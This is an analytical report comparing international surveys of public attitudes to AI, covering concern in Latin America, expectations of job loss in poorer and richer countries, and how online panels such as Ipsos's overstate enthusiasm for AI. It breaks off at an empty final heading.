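In 2026, 52% of adults in both Brazil and the United States were concerned about AI, according to АПН. Brazil's 4-point rise is small enough to be chance, but АПН names Brazil among the countries where concern grew most visibly among the young. If the rise is real and came entirely from adults under 35, about a third of Brazilian adults, concern in that group rose by about 12 points (4 / 0.34). АПН does not list Argentina or Mexico among the most concerned countries or those leaning toward excitement, so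 their position has probably changed little.

Latin America was already the region most fearful of AI in the 2019 World Risk Poll, before ChatGPT was released. The regional figure can't show whether Brazil already stood out then, but Lloyd's Register Foundation releases the poll's individual answers, so researchers could compare Brazil with its neighbors in both 2019 and 2021.

### What Latinobarómetro asked

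Latinobarómetro, a polling organization based in Chile, has asked about automation in far more Latin American countries than Pew has. It interviews 1,000 to 1,200 people in each country, mostly face to face, and its samples include people who are offline. In some countries, interviewers fill quotas at the last stage of sampling, so those samples are not strict probability samples.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analyzed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries across four rounds of the survey. They left out Nicaragua, which was not in the 2023 round, and Argentina, where too many answers were missing. The question changed from round to round.

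| Year | Statement | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will reduce more jobs than they create | 74–79% |
| 2018 | Robots could take my job or a family member's | 84% |
| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within 10 years | 42–48% |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job within 10 years | 45–49% |

Three of the figures are ranges because Cremaschi and colleagues sort respondents into four groups and give percentages for each. The share for the whole sample must lie between the lowest and highest of these percentages.

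Differences in wording probably explain most of the 2018 peak in fear reported by Cremaschi and colleagues, who treat the four questions as equivalent. A person can expect AI to destroy jobs in general without expecting to lose their own, and a question that includes family members gives people more reasons to agree. Nobody in the 2018 sample strongly disagreed, which is hardly possible among thousands of people, so that option was probably missing or merged with another.

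Only the 2020 and 2023 questions are similar enough to compare. Overall agreement changed little between those years, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 11–13% to 15–17%. With about 12,000 people in each round, a rise of 3 or 4 points is larger than chance would explain. The 2023 interviews took place early in the year, when ChatGPT was a few months old.

The results are weaker evidence about AI than the paper's title suggests. From 2018 on, the statements mentioned robots, not AI, and someone who fears a robot on a production line may have no opinion about chatbots. Some people also agree with any statement, which inflates agreement. If 10% of people do this, the 47% or so who agreed in 2023 would correspond to about 41% agreement among everyone else ((47 − 10) / 90).

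Cremaschi and colleagues also left out everyone who skipped any question used in their analysis, including the one about whether they lean politically left or right. Four survey rounds in 16 countries should give 64,000 to 77,000 interviews, so this excluded from a quarter to more than a third of respondents. The people who remain are probably better educated and more interested in politics than those left out.

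The paper concludes that people with less schooling were more afraid of losing their jobs, but its statistics leave the direction of this link in doubt. It defines a positive coefficient as more fear, yet interprets the mostly negative coefficients for the least educated as a sign of greater fear. It also concludes that people on the left were the most afraid, although the coefficients are slightly higher for people in the center.

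Brazilians chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" much more often than people elsewhere. Cremaschi and colleagues take this as a sign of deep division over automation. Brazil was the only country in the analysis where interviewers used Portuguese, so the translation of the answer options may have contributed. In Pew's survey, Brazilians were about as likely as Americans to choose the middle answer.

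### Surveys of who uses AI

LAPOP, a research program at Vanderbilt University, runs the AmericasBarometer, a survey of randomly selected adults across the Americas. Its *AmericasBarometer 2025/26 Master Questionnaire* (2025) describes generative AI as applications that produce text, images or audio in response to a command. Interviewers then ask whether people have used a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot in the last three months. Users say whether it was for personal reasons, work or education. Non-users give their main reason: they didn't need it, didn't know it existed, didn't know how to use it, worried about privacy or security, or something else.

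People who have not been online recently get these questions too, so the results can describe all adults. The option "didn't know they existed" also gives a rough measure of how many people are unaware of chatbots. But the questions capture worry only among non-users whose main reason for not using chatbots is privacy or security, so a Colombian who uses ChatGPT every day and fears for their job would be counted only as a user.

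Brazil's household technology survey, TIC Domicílios, has the same limit. Cetic.br, a research center within the organization that manages Brazil's internet addresses, interviews more than 20,000 people aged 10 and over at home. In the 2025 edition, about a third of internet users, roughly 50 million people, had used generative AI. The share was about seven in ten in the richest class and fewer than one in five in the poorest classes.

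About 85% of Brazilians are online, so the third of internet users who use AI make up a little over a quarter of the population. Brazil combines fairly wide use of AI with some of the highest concern about it anywhere. If Cetic.br added Pew's question about concern and excitement to its survey, it could show whether the people who use AI are also the ones who worry about it.

### Online surveys in Colombia, Chile and the Dominican Republic

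Surveys of volunteers find more positive attitudes in the region. *Tendencias en el desarrollo tecnológico, la percepción social y las iniciativas legales* (Gomez Pineda, 2025), a paper for the United Nations' telecommunications agency, uses Stanford's AI Index to place Brazil and Colombia among the countries where people are more excited than nervous about AI products. Pew's face-to-face survey found the reverse for Brazil. Chile is the only Latin American country in the AI Index comparison where people are more nervous than excited.

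Colombia was not in Pew's 2025 survey, so online polls supply much of the evidence on its attitudes to AI. Ipsos interviewed 4,003 people aged 16 and over in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in August and September 2024 for the foundation Luminate. About half opposed each of three government uses of AI:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Colombia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making decisions in court | 58 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
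| Drafting laws and regulations | 51 | 48 | 52 | 51 |
| Deciding who gets social benefits | 51 | 48 | 50 | 51 |

Colombians were as opposed as Mexicans on all three. Brazilians were no more opposed than anyone else, although they were much more worried than Mexicans in Pew's survey. Their worry may have little to do with how the government uses AI, or the Brazilians who join online panels may be less worried about AI than other Brazilians. The Ipsos poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

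In Chile, Universidad Autónoma has run a survey on AI every year since 2023. For *IIIa Encuesta de Percepción Social de la Inteligencia Artificial en Chile 2025*, Venegas Zúñiga, González Ibarra and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,376 adults through an online panel in late September. When asked whether AI was mainly a threat or an opportunity in their daily lives, 48% leaned toward opportunity, 23% toward threat, and 28% were unsure. These Chileans look more positive than those in Gomez Pineda's comparison, possibly because they were asked about their own lives, which tends to draw more hopeful answers than asking about a country.

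Venegas Zúñiga and colleagues call the sample representative because it spans ages, social classes and regions, and covers 180 municipalities where 83.9% of Chileans live. But including a municipality does not give everyone in it a chance of selection. More than nine in ten Chileans are online, so missing the offline population matters less than it would in Kenya. The larger problem is that people who join survey panels may like technology more than others of the same age and class.

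The differences between groups within the panel are more useful. In the richest class, 62% saw AI mainly as an opportunity and 17% as a threat. In the same class, 86% used AI in daily life, compared with 43% in the poorest. Asked what first came to mind about AI, 15% of the poorest group mentioned distrust or worry, the highest share of any class. Respondents also thought that AI mostly benefits the young, the educated and the rich, and only 2% of their answers named the poor. If poorer Chileans are underrepresented in the panel, or if those who join it are unusually enthusiastic, the true national share who see AI mainly as an opportunity is below 48%.

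The Dominican study is less nationally representative. For its *Estudio sobre las Oportunidades de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) circulated a digital questionnaire between April and June 2025 and analyzed 724 responses from students, professionals and public employees. Of the respondents, 39% had a postgraduate qualification and 38% were aged 15 to 19. UNDP deliberately chose groups with high exposure to new technology and acknowledges that the results do not apply to the whole population.

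Within this group, 69% used AI more than once a week and 69% were very or somewhat confident that AI systems are designed to benefit society. Yet 67% thought AI could replace jobs in the near future, so at least 36% must have held both views (69 + 67 − 100). The study is good evidence that educated Dominicans can trust AI and still expect it to replace jobs, but it can't show how common either view is among Dominicans overall.

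### Why might Latin Americans be wary?

People often attribute the region's wariness to distrust of institutions, insecure work or heavy use of social media. Researchers have tested only the first explanation in any detail, with mixed results.

Comparisons between countries give some support to the idea that distrust contributes to concern about AI. Only 33% of Argentines and 36% of Brazilians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively in 2025, compared with 50% of Mexicans. Across Pew's 25 countries, a straight-line fit shows that the share of people mainly concerned about AI is about 3.4 points higher for each 10-point drop in this trust. The fit predicts shares of 42% in Argentina, 41% in Brazil and 36% in Mexico. The actual figures were 39%, 48% and 35%. Low trust therefore fits the region's overall level of concern well, but it accounts for only about 5 points of the 13-point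 gap between Brazil and Mexico.

The link between trust in government and fear of losing work almost disappears when researchers compare individuals. Cremaschi and colleagues calculated that knowing a person's level of trust in government reduces uncertainty about their fear of losing work by about 0.1%, while knowing their country reduces it by 2% to 3%. They also found that in 2023, 45% of people who trusted institutions and were hopeful about the economy expected robots to take their jobs, compared with 48% of people who were distrustful and pessimistic. In 2017, the trusting group was slightly more likely to expect job losses.

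General trust in government differs from trust in its ability to regulate AI, and fear of losing a job is only one kind of concern. Distrust of government could still affect worries about surveillance or fraud, which Latinobarómetro's question doesn't cover.

There is less evidence on insecure work. People who expected the national economy to get worse were slightly more afraid of automation, but Cremaschi and colleagues had no data on whether respondents had a formal contract. National figures don't show a simple link between informal work and worry about AI. Brazilians worry more about AI than Mexicans do, although around four in ten Brazilian workers are in informal jobs, compared with more than half in Mexico. This may be because formal employees have more to lose.

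Nobody appears to have tested whether social media make Latin Americans more worried about AI. Brazilians are among the world's heaviest social media users, which fits that idea, but in Pew's surveys people who use the internet less tend to be more concerned about AI. Heavy users may see more alarming posts about AI but also more useful examples of it.

LAPOP could test all three explanations together by adding one question on concern about AI to its AmericasBarometer survey. The survey already covers trust in the president and congress, whether people's jobs come with pension contributions, and whether they use social media.

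*Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement* (Scartascini 2025) reports an Inter-American Development Bank experiment on how headlines about AI and jobs affect the policies people prefer. In an online LAPOP survey, 4,147 people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico were randomly assigned to read no headline or one of three. One headline warned that AI could eliminate up to 60% of jobs, another said that change would be slow, and the third said that AI would remove only pointless jobs. Everyone then chose what the government should do if AI reduced the need for workers: make firms keep their staff, tax people with jobs to support the unemployed, or not intervene.

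Because respondents were randomly assigned to the four groups, differences between the groups can show how the headlines affected them, even though they are not a random sample of the public. Respondents saw the headlines only after saying whether AI might replace their own job, so the experiment can show whether alarming news changes the policies people want, but not whether it makes them more afraid.

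## Do people outside the West expect AI to take their jobs?

Two international polls had nearly opposite results. In Pew's survey of spring 2026, people in rich countries were the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while people in poorer countries were less pessimistic and less sure. In Gallup International's poll a few months earlier, people in the Philippines, India and Indonesia were the most worried that AI would replace them at work, and Northern Europeans were among the least. The polls used different questions, but that can't explain the whole conflict. Differences in who answered probably matter more.

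### What people expect for their country

Pew Research Center asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. The American questionnaire also offers "not sure" as an answer to this question, but not to the one about concern and excitement.

Across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, according to TechSpot. Another 13% expected little difference, 9% expected more jobs and 25% were unsure. South Koreans and Australians were the most pessimistic (76% in both countries), followed by Americans (71%, up 7 points in two years). Pew had previously asked the question only in the US, so its surveys can't show whether pessimism is growing elsewhere.

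Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job gains (27%) than job losses (26%), and that difference is well within the margin of error. By comparison, only 5% of Americans expected job gains.

One reason for the pattern may be that rich countries have more jobs that AI can do. The International Monetary Fund, in *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Fagan's explanation is that people in rich countries have heard more about AI. South Korea fits the first explanation better, because relatively few people there had heard a lot about AI in 2025, yet South Koreans were among the most pessimistic about jobs a year later.

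### The Gallup International poll

The conflicting figures come from the Gallup International Association's End of Year Survey 2025. Gallup Pakistan describes the association as a network of more than 65 polling organizations. Its members interviewed 60,458 adults in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. These interviews ended before Pew's began in February, but the job results were not widely reported until later in the year.

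Respondents said how worried they were that AI could replace their job, from "very worried" to "not worried at all". People without paid work could say so instead. The question, as reported, set no time limit. Worldwide, 36% were worried, 46% were not, and 14% were outside the workforce. Gallup International subtracts the unworried share from the worried share to get a net score, which was −9 worldwide (the percentages are rounded).

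The scores were highest in the Philippines (+61), India (+40), Indonesia (+36), Peru (+33) and Ecuador (+25). They were lowest in Estonia (−45), Sweden (−44), Norway (−43), Denmark (−42) and Kazakhstan (−40). The Southeast Asian scores are the ones The Star published, so they measure fear for one's own job rather than worry about AI in general.

Low-income countries as a group scored +7, middle-income countries 0 and high-income countries −20. The typical middle-income country was therefore neutral, and the Philippines, India and Indonesia were outliers. Kazakhstan and Ukraine are also middle-income. Ukraine is among the ten least worried countries in Europe, according to Babel's *30% of Ukrainians fear that artificial intelligence will be able to replace*.

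### Do "not sure" answers explain the conflict?

In Pew's survey, at least 35% of adults in each of Kenya, Thailand, the Philippines, Colombia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka, India and Mexico were unsure how AI would affect jobs. If many of them would lean toward "fewer jobs" when pressed, the results understate pessimism in these countries.

Business Standard reports that 33% of Indians under 35 and 20% of those aged 50 and over in Pew's survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. If the share among people aged 35 to 49 falls between those figures, the share among all Indian adults would be 26% to 29%. That would make "not sure", at 35%, the most common answer in India, as TechSpot reports it was in Thailand and the Philippines.

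| Pew 2026, percent | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer jobs, all adults | about 28 | 71 |
| Not sure | 35 | 14 |
| Expect fewer jobs, leaving out the unsure | about 43 | 83 |
| Expect fewer jobs, if all the unsure did too | about 63 | 85 |

Excluding people who were unsure narrows the gap between the two countries only from 43 points to 40. Some unsure Indians may be pessimistic, but even if all of them expected job losses, the Indian share would be 63%, below the 71% of Americans who say they expect them.

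India scored +40 in the Gallup International poll. The score is the worried share minus the unworried share, so at least 40% of respondents were worried. That is at least 12 points higher than the share of Indians who expected fewer jobs in Pew's survey. Similarly, at least 61% of respondents in the Philippines were worried about their own job. In Pew's survey, more Filipinos were unsure than expected fewer jobs, so the share expecting fewer jobs must have been below half.

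### One's own job and the country's jobs

An accountant in Manila may expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys and still fear losing her own.

Elsewhere, people usually worry less about their own job than about jobs in general. The gap is clearest in Australia, where 76% of people expected fewer jobs in the country, but the net score for worry about their own job was −21. In Latin America, Latinobarómetro respondents were also much more likely to expect AI and robots to destroy jobs overall than to expect robots to take their own.

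Two online surveys allow a closer comparison of India and the United States. S&P Global (2026) asked internet users whether AI might replace their job. Nana Bianca's *Will AI Replace Jobs?* republishes results from a 2023 survey by University of Toronto researchers, who asked people in 21 countries whether a computer or machine would replace their job within ten years. The table shows both alongside Pew's results.

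| Survey | Question | Interviewed | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Fewer jobs in the country in 20 years | All adults | about 28 | 71 |
| S&P Global, 2026 | AI might replace own job | Internet users | about 67 | about 50 |
| Toronto, 2023 | Own job probably or definitely replaced in 10 years | Online respondents | 75 | 48 |

In the United States, the share of people who expect to lose their own job is about 20 points lower than the share who expect the country to lose jobs. In India, it is about 40 points higher. The change of question could explain this alone only if Indians reacted to it in the opposite way from Americans, Australians and Latin Americans. More likely, the online surveys reached a different set of Indians. Most American adults are online, so an online sample can resemble the public fairly well. In India, online surveys miss many farmers, laborers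 and older women, who are the people most likely to have no view about AI.

The time horizon probably matters little. Pew asked about 20 years rather than ten, which should have made its respondents more pessimistic about jobs, but those in India were less pessimistic. India also ranked ahead of the United States in the Toronto and S&P Global surveys, although one set a ten-year limit and the other apparently set none.

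### Who answered the Gallup International poll?

Gallup International's members interviewed people online in 37 countries, by telephone in 11 and face to face in 13. They used random samples in 26 countries, quotas in 33 and other non-probability methods in two. In four countries they interviewed only people in cities. The Express Tribune gives only totals, so its report doesn't show which methods they used in India or the Philippines.

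The scores themselves offer a clue. About two-thirds of Filipino adults have a job. Suppose only those people answered the question about worry, and let w be the worried workers and n the unworried ones, as percentages of all adults. Then

w + n = 66 and w − n = 61, which gives w = 63.5 and n = 2.5.

About 96% of Filipino workers, including farmers, fishers and bus drivers, would have to fear that AI will replace them, which is hard to believe. Either workers made up a much larger share of the sample than of the population, as they might in an online sample of city dwellers, or many people without jobs answered too. People without jobs did answer in Ukraine, where Babel reports that 40% of the temporarily unemployed were worried, the highest share of any group.

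Call center workers alone can't account for such a score in the Philippines. Outsourcing companies employ fewer than 2 million of the country's roughly 50 million workers, so even if all of those employees were worried, they would add only a few points.

In Pakistan, by contrast, 52% of respondents said they did no paid work, and nearly 26% couldn't or wouldn't answer. Another 13% were worried and 10% were not, for a net score of +3. More than half of the 23% who expressed an opinion were therefore worried (13 / 23 = 57%), although the Express Tribune's headline figure is that just 13% of Pakistanis are.

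If the share of people without paid work or without an answer had been as high in India as in Pakistan, India's score could not have exceeded about +22, even if every other Indian respondent had been worried. The share of adults who have a paid job and an opinion about AI is unlikely to be one of the larger differences between the two countries. The gap between India's +40 and Pakistan's +3 is therefore probably due more to whom the pollsters interviewed, or how they handled people without jobs, than to how the two publics feel.

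South Asia's published score of +22 matches the simple average of India's +40 and Pakistan's +3, which is 21.5. Weighting the two countries by population would raise it to about +35.

Pew's results are better for comparing countries, because Pew interviewed national samples face to face in India and other poorer countries. The Gallup International scores are evidence that many working people in India, Indonesia and the Philippines fear for their jobs, but they can't show what share of all adults do.

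### Why workers in poorer countries might still worry more

Worry about losing a job depends on how bad the loss would be as well as how likely it is. A Danish office worker can fall back on unemployment benefits and retraining, while most Filipinos have much less support, so a small risk could worry a Filipino more than a large one worries a Dane. This doesn't explain the views of Kazakhs and Ukrainians well, since they have weaker safety nets than Danes but are also relatively unworried.

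Differences by education give some further support. In the Gallup International poll, less educated people around the world had a net score of +1 and more educated people −14. Pew found the reverse in many middle-income countries, where richer and better educated people were more likely to expect job losses, although much of that gap arose because less educated people were unsure. Both results make sense if educated people know more about how AI could affect the economy but feel better able to adapt.

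Workers outside the West are also more likely to expect AI to improve their job. The Free Press Journal's *Indians Second In World To Feel 'AI Will Positively Impact Jobs'* reports on a survey of 38,000 working adults on six continents by ADP, a payroll company. The share who thought AI would improve their job in the next year was 27% in the Middle East and Africa, 19% in Latin America and 16% in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 13% in North America and 11% in Europe. In an Ipsos poll described by ISCA, the professional body for Singapore's accountants, people in Indonesia and Thailand were more positive than Americans and Europeans about AI's effect on their jobs. Indonesians are also among the most worried about being replaced.

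People can evidently feel both hope and fear about AI and work. In Gallup's test interviews, one South African said that AI "can very easily replace me in my industries" and then that it could make the world better for everybody. Pollsters would record that person as worried if they asked only about replacement, and as hopeful if they asked only about improvement.

### Young adults

In India, Indonesia and Malaysia, as well as Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden, adults under 35 were more likely than older people to expect AI to take jobs, according to The News International. Younger people worldwide were slightly more worried than older people in the Gallup International poll. In the S&P Global survey, young Indians were especially likely to believe AI will replace jobs.

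Three surveys with different questions and samples found the same pattern among young people, so this finding is firmer than any ranking of countries. Part of the age gap may still reflect older people's uncertainty, which Pew could check by comparing only people who gave a definite forecast. If the gap remains, it matters more in these countries than in Europe, because under-35s make up over two-fifths of Indian adults and will need work throughout the 20 years Pew asked about.

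### Will AI widen the gap between rich and poor?

In all 37 countries Pew surveyed in 2026, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, including in Pakistan, where people were the most likely to expect a narrower gap. People in rich countries were more likely to expect both a wider gap and job losses.

Nigerians were evenly split on how AI would affect jobs, but they too were more likely to expect inequality to grow than to shrink. These views are compatible, because AI could create well-paid work for programmers in Lagos while doing little for farmers in the north.

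"Not sure" answers distort the comparison between countries less on this question, because Indians were only slightly more likely to be unsure than people in the typical country. People in rich countries also find it hard to predict who will gain from AI. Those with a view mostly expect inequality to grow or stay the same, and the survey doesn't show that the public in any country expects AI to make its society more equal.

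## How much do online panels overstate enthusiasm for AI?

Online panels probably overstate enthusiasm for AI by 15 to 30 percentage points in middle-income countries. The error is much smaller in most rich countries, because nearly everyone is online and panel members are more like the rest of the public. Much of the contrast between an eager developing world and a worried West therefore comes from how pollsters find respondents, and the wording of the questions adds to it.

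### The surveys behind the headlines

Stanford's AI Index ranks Southeast Asians among the world's most optimistic people about AI, based mainly on the Ipsos AI Monitor. For the 2025 round, Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, nearly all of them online, and asked whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". About 80% of respondents in Indonesia, 79% in Thailand and 77% in Malaysia agreed, compared with 38% in the United States.

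Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 17 countries, nearly all of them rich. In 12 others, including Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, it describes its samples as "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent than the general population" and tells readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. The Indian sample covers only the top three social classes in cities and larger towns, so it excludes the roughly two-thirds of Indians who live in villages.

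The Indonesian sample was unusual. Of the 500 or so Indonesians in it, 91% said they had a good understanding of AI, while Pew Research Center found that same spring that 43% of Indonesian adults had heard nothing about AI.

For its autumn 2025 poll for Google, Ipsos combined its own panels with other firms' panels and "river sampling", which recruits people from websites they are visiting. Ipsos states that this method "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense", meaning that respondents are not drawn from a list of the whole population. In that poll, 80% of Nigerians, 69% of Indians and 69% of Mexicans were mainly excited about AI, compared with 33% of Americans.

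The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. According to their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), they invited members of "representative research panels" to answer online. They report that 76% of respondents in India were willing to trust AI and only 22% thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

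Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in this survey were disproportionately urban and highly educated. It also notes that the differences between countries remain after the researchers control for age and education. The panels' youth and schooling therefore probably do not explain the whole pattern. But panel members may still like technology more than others of the same age and schooling, as with the Chilean panel.

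### Coverage error

The size of the coverage error in an online survey can be written as a formula. Let o be the offline share of the population, and let "online" and "offline" stand for the share of each group that is hopeful about AI. The true share for the whole population is

(1 − o) × online + o × offline

A perfect online survey reports the online figure alone. Subtracting the true share from it gives

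coverage error = o × (online − offline)

Suppose 40% of a country's adults are offline, and 50% of adults online are hopeful about AI but only 25% of those offline are. An online panel would show 50%, while the true share is 40%. The 10-point error is the offline share multiplied by the gap between the two groups (0.40 × 25).

The real difference between people with and without internet access may be smaller. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without it. If 40% of people are offline, this 16-point difference would lead an online panel to overstate the share who expect AI to mostly help by about 6 points. If 20% are offline, the error would be about 3 points.

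Errors of this size can't explain results like Nigeria's 80%. But the formula assumes that panel members are typical of people online, and they often aren't. The full error has two parts:

panel − truth = (panel − online) + o × (online − offline)

The first part can be large, as it is in Brazil. In the poll for Google, 74% of Brazilians had used generative AI in the previous year. In Brazil's household technology survey, about a third of internet users had done so, or a little over a quarter of the whole population. The panel's figure was therefore about 46 points too high for the population as a whole. About 5 of those points come from leaving out people who are offline, and the other 41 come from differences between panel members and other internet users. The two surveys cover different ages (18 and over, and 10 and over) and word the question differently, but neither difference could plausibly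 explain such a large gap.

Weighting doesn't solve this. Ipsos weighted the Google poll by sex, age, region and, where it had the figures, education, so a 45-year-old teacher in Recife who joins a panel and uses ChatGPT every day can represent one who does neither. Africa.com's poll of its own audience has the same problem to a greater degree.

### Indonesia in both kinds of survey

In 2025, about 80% of Indonesians told Ipsos that AI excited them, while 14% told Pew that they were more excited than concerned. The interviews took place within the same few months, so opinion had little time to change, and the 66-point gap must come from differences in the samples and questions.

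If Pew had surveyed only Indonesians who are online, the share who were mainly excited could have been higher than the national figure of 14%, but only up to a point. Poushter and colleagues don't publish separate Indonesian results by internet use. Even if half of Indonesians were offline and none of them were mainly excited, the share among those online would be 28% (14 / 0.50). If three-quarters of Indonesians were online, which is closer to the actual figure, the share could be at most 19%.

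Concern could have fallen further in a sample limited to people online. The widest gap that Poushter and colleagues highlight is in Greece, where 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of everyone else and 47% of all Greeks. If the same ratio between the heaviest internet users and the public held in Indonesia, about 14% of those users would have been mainly concerned, compared with 32% of all Indonesians. A sample of everyone online would include many lighter users, so its figure would be between 14% and 32%. Concern's 18-point lead over excitement in Pew's survey might have shrunk to a few points or disappeared, but the share who were mainly excited would still have been far below 80%.

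The difference in questions explains much more of the gap, because Ipsos, like Gallup, asks about each feeling separately. In Pew's survey, 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited and 49% were equally excited and concerned, so 63% felt at least as much excitement as concern. Many of them would presumably agree that AI excites them. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesian respondents said AI excited them and 43% said it made them nervous, so at least 23% must have said both.

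This still doesn't explain the whole gap between 14% and 80%. Pew and Ipsos both surveyed 14 high-income countries in 2025. In every one, the share who told Ipsos that AI excited them was no higher than the share who told Pew that they were mainly or equally excited. The median difference was about 22 points. Among Americans, the share was 38% in the Ipsos survey and 48% in Pew's. If Indonesians had followed the typical pattern, about 41% would have told Ipsos that they were excited.

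That leaves nearly 40 points to explain. Chance can account for about 5 of them, according to the interval Ipsos gives for samples of 500. The rest probably reflects both the kind of Indonesians who join panels and acquiescence. The comparison can't separate the two, so 40 points overstates the effect of the sample alone.

### Separating the sample from the question in six countries

The poll for Google is a cleaner test because it didn't use agree/disagree statements. It asked people whether they were excited, mostly excited but somewhat concerned, mostly concerned but somewhat excited, or concerned. Unlike Pew's question, it had no middle option.

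In the United States, Ipsos and Pew both used panels recruited by random sampling, so their results there differ mainly because of the question. In Pew's survey, 10% of Americans were mainly excited and 38% were equally excited and concerned. In the Google poll, 33% chose one of the two excited answers. If everyone in Pew's mainly excited group would choose an excited answer in the Google poll, about 60% of the equally excited and concerned group would have to do the same (23 / 38).

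The table applies the same 60% to Pew's results in other countries, leaving out people who gave no answer. In Brazil, for example, 10.5% of those who answered were mainly excited and 39% were in the middle, so the expected share is 10.5 + 0.60 × 39 ≈ 34%.

| | Expected from Pew's results | Found by the Google poll | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 52 | 80 | 28 |
| Brazil | 34 | 61 | 27 |
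| Mexico | 43 | 69 | 26 |
| Argentina | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| South Africa | 48 | 65 | 17 |
| India | 53 | 69 | 16 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much the panel overstates excitement. In the ten high-income countries where the Google poll used the same kind of panel, the median difference from the expected figure was only 3 points. Results ranged from about 5 points below that figure in Japan to about 15 above it in Italy, so a panel can be inaccurate in a rich country too.

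The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that people with mixed feelings split the same way in every country. Brazilians with mixed feelings may lean toward excitement more than Americans do. But even if everyone with mixed feelings leaned toward excitement, the expected share of excited people would be 49% in Brazil, 63% in Mexico and 70% in Nigeria, all below what the Google poll found. In Argentina, South Africa and India, a strong enough lean toward excitement could explain the whole difference. The two surveys were also several months apart, though Pew's 2026 results show no change in Brazil or Nigeria large enough to affect this comparison.

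Questions about jobs show that the online panel isn't always the main reason a poll finds more enthusiasm for AI. Stanford HAI reports that in the Google poll, more than 60% of people in South Korea, Nigeria and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. A few months later, 76% of South Koreans told Pew that they expected fewer jobs. Almost all South Koreans are online, so leaving out offline people can't explain the gap. The Google poll offered only two options, new jobs or lost ones, while Pew's question also had neutral and "not sure" answers and asked about the next 20 years. It is unclear whether these differences are enough to reverse the result.

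### What happened when Ipsos changed its Indian sample

Ipsos changed how it found respondents in India, which created something close to an experiment. In 2024 (Ipsos, 2024) and 2025, it interviewed about 2,200 urban Indians each year, about 1,800 face to face and 400 online. For the 2026 round, it interviewed 1,000 people, all online and all from the highest class in the system that Indian market researchers use to rank households by education and possessions (Ipsos, 2026).

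| Percent of Indian respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI products | 63 | 65 | about 80 |
| Nervous about AI products | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| See more benefits than drawbacks | 62 | 67 | 80 |
| Trust AI not to discriminate | 63 | 67 | 80 |

The share of Indians giving each of the three positive answers rose by 13 to 15 points in the year the sample changed, after rising by only 2 to 5 points the year before. The new sample is a better explanation for most of the jump than a real rise in enthusiasm, which is unlikely given the trend elsewhere. Ipsos (2026) found that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell between 2025 and 2026 in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both years.

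Even this comparison understates how much affluent internet users differ from the Indian public, because the earlier samples already left out villages and the poorest townspeople. The Ipsos report on the 2026 results calls its respondents "affluent Indian online consumers" throughout. A headline that shortened this to "Indians" would extend the finding to 1.4 billion people.

About 63% of the affluent group were nervous, nearly the same share as in the broader urban sample a year earlier. At least 43% of the affluent group must therefore have been both excited and nervous. Wealthier, better-connected Indians seem to be more hopeful about AI than other urban Indians, but about as worried.

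### What panels are good for

Online panels are fast. Ipsos covered 30 countries in two weeks in 2025, while Pew needed more than three months for 24. Panels are also cheap enough to repeat every year with dozens of questions, which lets researchers compare the same people's answers across questions. Ipsos used such comparisons to test explanations for the optimism gap, the difference between poorer and richer countries in how people feel about AI. A country's median age explained little. Excitement about AI tended to be highest in countries where people expected it to help the economy. That relationship could hold among the wider public even if panels overstate the level of excitement.

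Changes in a panel's results over time are often more reliable than its results for any one year. If a panel overstates excitement by 20 points every year, the error cancels when one year is subtracted from another. In Indonesia, the share who were excited went from 75% in 2023 to 76% in 2024 and 80% in 2025, which suggests stable or slowly growing enthusiasm among Indonesians who are online. These comparisons are reliable only if the pollster keeps recruiting the same kind of people, and a panel can change gradually without any decision by the pollster as cheaper phones bring poorer people online.

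The best-known trend, India's 14-point rise in nervousness between 2024 and 2025, comes mostly from face-to-face interviews, although the AI Index presents it alongside online polling. The survey used the same design in both years. With 2,200 interviews a year and a design effect of 2, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the rise. The result covers only urban Indians, not villagers.

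The choice of starting year also makes the rise look steeper. In 2023, 58% of Indians in the Ipsos survey were nervous. That share fell by 7 points before rising by 14, so the increase over two years was only 7 points if Ipsos used the same design in 2023. Ipsos concludes from its 2026 results that attitudes around the world have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

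Panels are also a good way to learn what people who already use AI think of it. Someone studying how Nigerian freelancers use chatbots would learn little from a national sample in which a third of respondents had never heard of AI. In the Google poll, 91% of Nigerians who had used AI said they had used it for work, compared with 58% of American users. The Nigerian respondents were probably more educated than Nigerian users in general, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that AI matters to the working lives of at least some Nigerians.

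### Interviews with Claude users

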